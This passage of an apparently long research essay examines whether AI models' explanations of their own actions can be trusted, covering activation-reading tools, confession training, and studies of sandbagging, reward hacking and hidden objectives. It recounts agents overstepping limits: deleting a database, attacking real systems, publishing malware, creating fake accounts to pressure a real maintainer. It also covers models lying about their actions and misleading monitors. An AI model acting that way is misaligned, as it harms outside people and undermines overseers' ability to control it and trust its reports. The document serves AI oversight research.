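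These error rates all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Investigators care about claims such as "the model suspects that this is a test", which can't be checked that way, and nobody knows whether they are false more or less often. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) question whether tools of this kind reveal a model's inner workings or only information about its input. A verbaliser that detects a safety test from the activation could report that the model suspects a test because a model plausibly would, which is how Nisbett and Wilson's outsider reasoned, with slightly less information.

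Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to address this doubt by changing how suspicious the model ought to be. When they made test scenarios more realistic, the tool reported suspicion equally often or less often in all 11 sets of tests. When they strengthened the model's internal pattern for being tested, the tool reported suspicion more often, even in tests where the model never mentioned it. The readings therefore move in the right direction, though any particular reading could still be wrong. The tool can also miss suspicion. In one blackmail scenario, it detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

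### A record of the action?

Courts and accident investigators rarely have a record of what someone was thinking at the time, as with the Kegworth captain's theory about the smoke. With a model, an investigator can sometimes find out whether a thought came before or after the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues required Opus 4.6 to use a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The readout suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing its computation agreed. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

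The activations are the record here, and the verbaliser's paragraphs are an interpretation of it. Activations have a major advantage over a prosecutor's notes or an official's file, because the model doesn't compose them for a reader. An investigator can also recreate them later by running the same model on the same transcript. The verbaliser is a less independent source, because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, and with a closed model the developer would normally have to train and run it. But it has two advantages over asking the model a follow-up question, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. It receives a single activation, so it has less opportunity to reread the whole transcript and construct a plausible explanation. Its training also rewards it for describing what the activation contains, even if the model itself would tend not to report it.

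Even an accurate description shows only what information was present, which may not be what caused the action. A model's activations can include the fact that a file is a duplicate when the model deletes it because it is old. To check the cause, an investigator would have to change the activation and see whether the model still deletes the file, as the researchers did with the rabbit. They recommend using the tool mainly to generate hypotheses and then testing these with other methods. So a verbaliser's description shouldn't decide a dispute without other evidence, but it could help an investigator choose which counterfactual test to run, including one for a cause that nobody had suspected.

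The tool also writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so it is impractical to use it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and agents often produce far more than that. Each version of the tool reads only one layer, and what it reveals can depend on which layer that is. When researchers gave a model a hidden motive, a version trained near the middle of the network revealed the motive, while versions trained on a later layer revealed only some of the resulting habits.

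## Training models to report truthfully on what they did

Reading a model's activations is expensive, and the tools for it can produce plausible but false explanations. Developers can also train the model to answer truthfully when asked what it did. To do this, they have to reward something other than how convincing an answer is, which is hard because that is often all the scorer can judge.

### What ordinary rewards teach

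In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model rewarded for answers people like may therefore learn to describe its actions in ways people like. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) says that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty, and that models can become too agreeable when training relies heavily on people's preferences.

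Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward favours bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a short program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm this. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the reward pays a fixed amount, b, for the answer "correct" whatever the program. A confirmed bug pays r, and the model's attempts to demonstrate one succeed with probability p. On a buggy program, bluffing always pays b and an honest attempt pays p × r on average, so honesty should survive training if

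p × r ÷ b > 1

One of their coding models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unsupported "correct".

The rule held up well in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing, although in some runs it fell sharply before recovering. Runs below the threshold usually ended in bluffing, unless the model got better at honest attempts quickly enough to change the calculation. When honesty collapsed on one set of logic puzzles, a simple probe could still find the right answer in the model's activations, so the model was bluffing rather than making mistakes.

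Rewarding the honest verdict too much also backfired. When the average reward for an honest attempt was three times that for a bluff, both coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An agent's claim that it did a job properly is much like the verdict "correct", because checking it can take as long as redoing the job. Developers may therefore get bluffs if they reward admissions too little, or false admissions if they reward them too much.

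When the reward ignores admissions, how often models admit failure becomes unpredictable. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average fell only from 68% before training to 63% after, so the reward didn't consistently teach concealment. In another experiment, tiny rounding differences in the computation made the rate vary from 19% to 85%. Penalising a model for drifting from its original way of responding after a failure made admissions much more consistent, though the smaller models then solved fewer puzzles.

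### A separate report, rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, gives the model a second place to write, with its own reward:

1. The model answers the user, and training scores the answer as usual for correctness, helpfulness, style and so on.
2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
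3. A separate judge, also a model, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. That score affects only the confession. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, and denying it doesn't increase that reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to make it scheme, hack rewards, break instructions and make up facts. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

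The judge doesn't know whether the model really followed its instructions, so a model might learn to write confessions that persuade it whether or not they are true. OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. Asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, such tricks fooled the judge more often when it scored the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

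In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by saying that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them has the higher expected reward. It might also have a 50% chance of tricking the judge of its confession. But if it can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge accepts this more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than trying to trick the judge.

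The argument works best for misconduct that is easy to demonstrate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Barak and colleagues' post objected that a model might do something humans would struggle to notice, then report what a human would have concluded from the visible signs. Such a report would be as hard to check as the original work. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it wrong. The model would then earn more reward by staying silent about the manipulation than by reporting it. The word-counting experiment doesn't address this objection, because anyone can count the words once the model has pointed out the problem.

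### What a confession leaves out

OpenAI says that nearly all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Even an honest report can't include a mistake the model hasn't detected. The rigid format also limits what a report covers. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without mentioning problems they didn't think to ask about, and that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal those problems.

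Their follow-up, published in January 2026, used a newer and somewhat better version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction, while the untrained version was more often unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did this to stay below the limit.

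Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases, which is fair if the aim is to detect misconduct. For someone who wants to know why the model gave wrong answers, the confession omits the main fact. Confessions also did worse than chains of thought in many tests of whether a monitor could detect the influence of a hint or bias, though they helped in some. Barak and colleagues point out that these tests are a poor fit for confessions, which report wrongdoing rather than what influenced an answer. That is also a reason not to treat a confession as an explanation.

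OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and had not trained models with the method at large scale. The company doesn't seem to have said whether any of its released models use confessions.

### Rewarding a model for naming the cause

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, July 2026), from University College London and Imperial College London, describes a method that rewards a model's explanations for naming what influenced its answer. In one example, a model has to say whether Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, wanted to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" and ask again. A faithful explanation should mention the word if the answer changes from helpfulness to credit, and leave it out if the answer stays the same. The model earns a reward of 1 when its explanation gets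 this right and 0 otherwise.

No single answer key can work for every model, because inserting "secretly" might change one model's answer and not another's, and training can change how the same model responds to it. Cheah and colleagues say they used reinforcement learning for this reason, since it can calculate the reward from the model's current behaviour. In practice, they measured which insertions mattered only once, before training, and used those labels throughout. They acknowledge that the labels may have become inaccurate as the model changed, and that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match them.

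They compared this with supervised training, in which a model learns to copy correct answers. Here each answer was a "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed the model's decision. The scores below are correlations between an insertion's real influence and what the model predicted or mentioned.

| Training | Inserted word, Llama 3.1 8B | Inserted word, Qwen3 8B | User's hint, Llama 3.1 8B | User's hint, Qwen3 8B |
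|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predicts influence) | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Supervised (predicts influence) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement (mentions influence) | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Half the test cases involved a real influence, so if a model missed real influences as often as it predicted false ones, a correlation of 0.66 would mean it was right about 83% of the time. The supervised models learned to predict influence but still didn't mention it when explaining their answers, and often said the word had no effect. Reinforcement learning taught them to mention it.

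The comparison between the two kinds of training isn't quite fair, because the supervised models practised answering yes or no while the others practised writing explanations. Supervised training on good explanations might have done better. The paper also reports identical scores for the two methods on users' hints, to three decimal places and for both models, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

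The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to new sets of questions, with a correlation of up to 0.69, but barely to a different kind of influence. Llama models trained on inserted words scored 0.18 on users' hints, equivalent to being right about 59% of the time. Training on hints didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. So even if a model has been trained to admit that a teacher's opinion swayed it, an overseer shouldn't expect it to admit other influences.

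Cheah and colleagues also checked for ways of earning the reward without being faithful. Mentioning every insertion would score zero on the balanced test, as would mentioning none. The trained models didn't copy more of the question into their explanations to include the right word, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the insertion out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, and they give an overseer less to read.

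More fundamentally, two passages of the paper conflict on whether the final tests used the trained model's current decisions or the original model's. If they used the original model's, the scores would show that the trained model could explain how the original one decided, which is less useful for holding the trained model to account.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Overseers face much broader problems than planted words or hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that another training method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They built CHIVE, a system to find what causes a model's behaviour when nobody has planted a cause. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model looks for odd behaviour in the responses,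 edits the prompt in several ways and reruns it to see which edits change the behaviour.

For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

The researchers then trained models on thousands of these experiments. They showed a model its own transcript, proposed an edit and asked whether it would have changed the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by 15 or less. These answers came from rerunning the model, so sounding persuasive gave no advantage.

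Training improved both models in the study, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They did better on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which the training hadn't included. The improvement transferred much more broadly than in Cheah and colleagues' study, but it was in yes-or-no predictions rather than explanations.

Even after training, the models were no better at telling which edits would matter than Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider reading the same transcripts. Giving Opus tools that read the model's activations, including natural language autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

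Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the training seems to have taught them facts about a model's habits that any capable outsider could learn. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found instead that a model explained itself better than other models could, including more capable ones. The studies used different tasks, so both results may be right, but it is still unclear whether training can bring out self-knowledge that an outsider lacks.

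Predicting the effect of an edit isn't very useful when an investigator can make the edit and rerun the model. An open-ended explanation would be more useful, because it could name a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations, using the investigator's own explanations as examples. The larger model's accuracy at saying whether a planted hint had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model didn't improve.

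For behaviour that nobody had planted, the new explanations helped weaker models predict what the trained model would do, but made stronger models' predictions less accurate. The trained models had learned to propose confident, specific experiments, but the results they predicted were often wrong. This is the clearest evidence for the worry that training models on reports teaches them to persuade. The explanations used as examples were often compelling, but Karvonen and colleagues thought many were partly wrong. Training models to copy them rewarded the style of a careful investigation, whether or not the conclusion was true.

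### Admitting mistakes and hidden objectives

Training a model to make small admissions can affect whether it makes much larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them, the model answered a school-level question wrongly and then admitted, when asked, that the answer was false. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed that the answer was correct.

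The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective that its instructions told it to keep confidential. In one task, it had to organise a day trip while also sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The newly trained version nearly always admitted it, and claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

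The low rate of false admissions shows that the model hadn't just learned to say yes. Another experiment tested whether it had learned only to recite an admission. The researchers chose hard questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer, presumably because it believed that answer. When they trained it to say those answers were false, it mostly stopped revealing hidden objectives. When they trained it to say they were true, as it apparently believed, much of the effect returned. Both versions taught the same phrases, so the benefit seems to depend on training the model to report what it believes.

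However, the model was reporting what it had been told to do. The hidden objective was in its prompt, where it could reread it, and it reported the objective whether or not it had carried it out. The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. The model may therefore have revealed the objective partly because it was ignoring the order to keep it secret, though Li and colleagues think this was unlikely to be the main cause.

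A model's transcript doesn't show the objectives it acquired in training, so training it to report them is harder. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have particular habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy describe its own habit. They tested it on 56 other models with concerning behaviours, all trained not to confess. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

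Like confessions, the adapter was better at revealing what a model did than why. One test model had learned dozens of odd habits because it was trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. The adapter revealed 16 of 52 habits, but the model never reported the objective behind them all, which was to get a high score.

After supervised training, the researchers showed the adapter pairs of reports and trained it to favour the accurate one over a plausible but wrong one. This preference training raised the rate of correct descriptions on both familiar and unfamiliar behaviours. It addresses persuasive falsehoods more directly than supervised training alone, but it requires someone to know which report is true.

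### False admissions

The adapter still reported habits that models didn't have. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that did sandbag, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't. Such a report was therefore about twice as likely when the model did sandbag, which would raise an overseer's estimate that it did from 50% to about 68%. The invented habits tended to come from the adapter's own training examples, especially when it was applied to the original model, which had none of them.

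Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead, so repeating the question would make the false report look more credible. Their own adapter, which also uses the model's training data, detected all seven behaviours in their tests and roughly halved the rate of invented ones.

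Some models make false admissions even without an adapter. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how models answered questions about traits such as making up citations and promoting oneself. Llama-3.3-70B, the model used in most of the adapter experiments, admitted to four traits it had never been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Even if Llama always admitted to traits it had, its admission would have a likelihood ratio of only about 5, compared with 40 or more for the Qwen models. These figures are rough because each trait had only 40 questions, but an investigator clearly needs a separate false-admission rate for each model.

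Training a model to report can also change how it behaves on other tasks, because confession training and the training on small admissions both change the weights it uses for them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off while the main model works. The adapter can't make the main model less obedient, but its reports may still be wrong.

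### Immunity for models and for pilots

Rewarding a model for confessing resembles the protection that American regulators give pilots who report their own mistakes, because both make hiding the truth less rewarding. Barak and colleagues compare a confession to an anonymous tip line, except that the model collects a reward for turning itself in and keeps any reward it earned by misbehaving.

Neither pilot reporting programs nor confession training can reveal an error that the pilot or model hasn't noticed, but they treat deliberate violations differently. Pilots get no immunity for them, while a model in confession training gets a higher reward for admitting that it cheated deliberately. Barak and colleagues expect deliberate cheating to be the easiest kind to confess because the model can show how it did it. Developers can reward these confessions because they can still train the model to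 stop cheating, as long as they don't use the confessions to do so. A regulator who promised pilots immunity for deliberate violations would lose the power to deter them.

Pilots' reports are also voluntary, whereas a developer can require a model to confess after every answer and compare the confession with the full transcript. Once someone has measured how many confessions are false, developers could therefore use them to estimate how often models misbehave, as well as to find examples.

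Regulators protect pilots from punishment without grading their reports, but confession training rewards reports that satisfy a judge, which brings back some of the pressure to please that it was meant to remove. It also protects only the reward for the original answer. If developers used confessions to find bad answers and then trained the model against them, the model would again be penalized for admitting violations. A pilot in that position might stop trusting the regulator's promise, but a model could learn to confess less without knowing about any promise, because training had made admissions less likely.

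## Questioning AI agents after real incidents

After an incident, investigators usually have a transcript of what an AI agent did. They can check the agent's account of events against the transcript, but its account of why it acted is much harder to check.

### Three early cases

In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave models a goal and a chance to pursue it covertly, for example by switching off a monitoring program. It then questioned the models that had done so. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. Apollo found that o1's denials were false by checking them against a log of its actions. The log didn't show why o1 had acted as it did, and Apollo couldn't read its full chain of thought.

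The research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). The model often claimed to have run computer code that it had no means of running. In one conversation, it said it had used a program to find a prime number. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. That explanation had to be false, because the model hadn't run a program and so had no output to copy.

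In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. When he asked why, it said it had panicked, and it called the deletion a catastrophic failure. It also said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it. The missing records confirmed the deletion, but nobody could check whether panic was the cause. An agent that readily accepts blame can still be wrong about the cause, even though its confession may sound more honest than a denial.

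### Real attacks on a "simulated" internet

By 2026, investigators of agent incidents could often read the model's full chain of thought and rerun the model. Several incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into practice computers to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models doing these exercises broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open.

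In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet early in a run of 1,881 actions and spent most of the rest of the run trying to publish malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside machines installed the software before the library removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately test new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

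In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. After finding many real websites, it called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". At one point it recognised that publishing to the real library would be an unacceptable attack, but then it concluded, fairly confidently, that the library was a simulation.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic said that the incidents it knew of were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Its evidence was Claude's chain of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew this inference and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

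Unlike the prosecution's notes in Foster's case, this contemporaneous record couldn't expose the story, because it contained the same story. The record would also have misled an automated overseer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half.

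### Stopping the run to ask

To find out whether the model's stated belief was genuine, Anthropic questioned it at many points in the transcript:

1. Cut the transcript at a chosen point.
2. Add a message from a human, such as a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems.
3. Have the model answer, usually many times.

Nobody asked Mythos 5 these questions during the incident. Each answer comes from a copy of the model that was given the transcript up to the point where it was cut off, with the task still unfinished. The copy therefore has an incentive to give answers that let it continue, but it has no outcome to justify yet.

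A court or an angry customer would normally ask for an explanation after the run had ended. By then, software had twice replaced earlier parts of Mythos 5's transcript with a summary, so a copy of the model asked why it had chosen its plan would have had to work from the latest summary. Anthropic's results show how models answer when an overseer interrupts them, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations that models give after finishing.

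### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 was capable of recognising the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model the result of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether a real or a simulated system had produced it. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be real. During the incident itself, the chain of thought clearly labelled an output as real in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1%. It described the output as simulated in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%. (Three is 1% of about 300, so the analysis presumably covered only part of the run.)

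The comparison is a little unfair to the model. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original was free to say nothing. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, which was a good reason to doubt that what it saw was real.

But that reason could justify only limited doubt. Suppose the instructions made a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent outputs would then make the real internet more likely, because 2⁷ is 128, which is more than 99. The outputs weren't independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one website could probably fake others, so the model would have needed more than seven. But it received a great many and almost never treated one as evidence against a simulation.

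In another incident, an unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it had reached was real. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while separate copies of the model labelled 66% of the same evidence as real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic reran this stage, the model made the same mistake 75% of the time, so it wasn't a fluke.

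### Timing, audience and pressure

Mythos 5's answers about real-world effects depended heavily on when it was asked. Just after it committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share was around 60% a hundred actions later and about 15% by action 250. It fell to almost nothing after the first summary and jumped after the second. It was near zero when the model published the software, and finally settled near 30%.

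An overseer who asked early would have concluded that the model knew the risk, while one who asked during publication would have concluded that it was unaware of it. Anthropic thinks the early answers suggest that the model knowingly did things that might be harmful. The jumps after the two summaries suggest that a summary's wording can matter as much as the evidence behind it. In a separate incident, described below, the software's summary referred to real people as "personas". A model that reads such a summary gets the earlier conclusion without the observations that cast doubt on it.

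The promise of privacy described earlier also raised the rate at which the model acknowledged possible harm from 13% to 27%. The promise may have revealed concerns the model otherwise suppresses, but it may also have hinted that the questioner expected a secret. Because the systems were real, the private answers were more often factually correct, but they weren't necessarily better reports of what the model had believed.

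Some questions came close to supplying the answer. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The model conceded in every answer that it had no permission.

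A user also told the research model that it had accepted evidence for a simulation and explained away evidence against one, then asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and conceded it fully in 60% of them. These concessions were correct, but a model that gives in to any accusation would have made them too. Researchers could test for this by making the same accusation about reasoning that had been fair.

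Mythos 5 conceded less readily. When it admitted some chance of real harm, usually a small one such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it took back the admission and said everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%, so in at least 37% it did neither. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to at most 2%.

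Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes. A model could sincerely change its mind, but here it was challenged without being given any new evidence. It reacted like people who have to justify a choice they have already committed to.

### Changing the reason to see if the action changes

If Mythos 5 published the software because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by adding technical signs of a real system to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then letting it continue for five turns. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. One copy wrote that it was looking at either the real library or "a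 very complete simulation" and that it was proceeding regardless.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. After reading this, no copy published the software by the original route, although 22% searched for a simulated way to do it. The stated belief therefore had some relevance, because knowing for certain that the system was real changed the model's behaviour. But the explanation "I thought it was a simulation" leaves out that the model apparently needed only some doubt about whether the system was real, not confidence that it was simulated.

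Anthropic tested the other two models' stated reasons in a similar way.

| Model and stated reason | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the system was simulated | Added signs of a real system | Actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5: the system was simulated | Stated that the system was real | Publishing by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7: it had authorisation | Added evidence that the company was real | Use of the company's system was 67%, compared with 69% before |
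| Opus 4.7: it had authorisation | Added a notice forbidding access | Use of the system fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7: it had authorisation | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | Use of the system fell to 0% |
| Research model: it stopped because the company was real | Replaced the company with a fictitious one | Stopping fell from 5.5% of runs to 0% |

Opus 4.7 gave the best explanation. The model had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that didn't change its behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission did. An operator who believed the explanation would set clear limits on what the model could access, and those limits would work. However, the explanation makes the model sound more careful than it was. When Anthropic reran key moments, questions about ownership or permission appeared in the chain of thought in only 1.5%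 of runs.

The research model gave a true but weak reason for stopping. It had broken into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company and declared that company outside the exercise. It did matter that the company was real, since no run stopped when the company was fictitious. But the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, so Anthropic thinks its restraint may have been luck. Someone who read only the original transcript would have had far too much confidence in that restraint.

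In the reruns, having already started on a plan also seems to have made Mythos 5 more likely to continue it, a cause that none of these explanations mentioned. Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. When three of its own turns came in between, it stopped only 40% of the time. An overseer could therefore repeat the limits throughout a long task, whatever the model says about its motives.

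These tests can't recreate the incidents exactly. Another Claude model simulated the computers in the longer reruns, and each rerun began from a transcript that already contained the original model's behaviour. The comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage, because most of these problems affect both sides.

### Unspoken doubts

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's activations. One tool scored how closely each activation resembled those that usually come before a particular word. Patterns for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the sentences themselves expressed no doubt.

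The researchers also used natural language autoencoders, the tools that turn activations into paragraphs of English. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the paragraphs indicated that it was real. For example, the model described a payment page as simulated, while the paragraph described it as a real page that had just loaded.

But the tool can confabulate. It could have inferred from the text that the payment page was genuine and added the word "real", even if the model had not drawn that conclusion. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the tool describes simulated pages as real.

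The tool also described some follow-up answers as rationalisations. Of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) gave a stable signal of rationalisation. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its actions were acceptable, so "building a justification for continuing" may describe only the text, not a hidden motive.

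For the research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued the task anyway. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. Those answers are a useful control, but only if there are enough of them. If the signal appears in about 5% of answers, a group of 15 will contain none nearly half the time.

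Anthropic says the internal evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right. The main reasons to doubt the model's stated belief are its behaviour when the evidence changed and its inconsistent answers.

### A real person called a persona

The models in Anthropic's cases reached the internet by mistake, whereas the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately connected its own exercises to it. AISI's *Incident Report* described sustained, unsanctioned action by models in those exercises, directed at real people and organisations. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says AISI reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

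In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to open-source software, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the software into accepting it. The change was never accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

During this attack, the agent was challenged about something it had already done, which mostly doesn't happen in the later experiments. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply to a maintainer: "I don't think your warning is fair." The Record reports that, when challenged, the agent said the malicious content had been included by accident.

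A summary of the run, made when the agent was about to submit the change, contradicts that explanation. It already listed hiding malicious code in the change as a planned step, so the agent was concealing its purpose rather than confabulating. The agent may have treated the lie as part of an exercise against an invented character, but the maintainer was real and received a false explanation.

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) found that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In September, Anthropic had said that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four earlier incidents.

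### Saying that an attack is harmful and continuing it

AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), on the same day as Anthropic's. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious change and replaced its misleading wording, such as "personas", with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. They gave the edited summary to copies of the model. Some resumed the task with simulated computers, and others answered questions about the maintainer.

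When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, all 25 copies that resumed the task continued the attack. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped all but 3 of 25 copies.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but it also said that attacking would cause harm. The answer therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of whether a model would attack, and an overseer could not have used it to tell which models would.

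The size of the gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The others were less likely to attack while acknowledging that the maintainer was real, even though they had attacked while acknowledging harm. For half of the models that attacked, an investigator who asked only one of the two questions would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one they asked.

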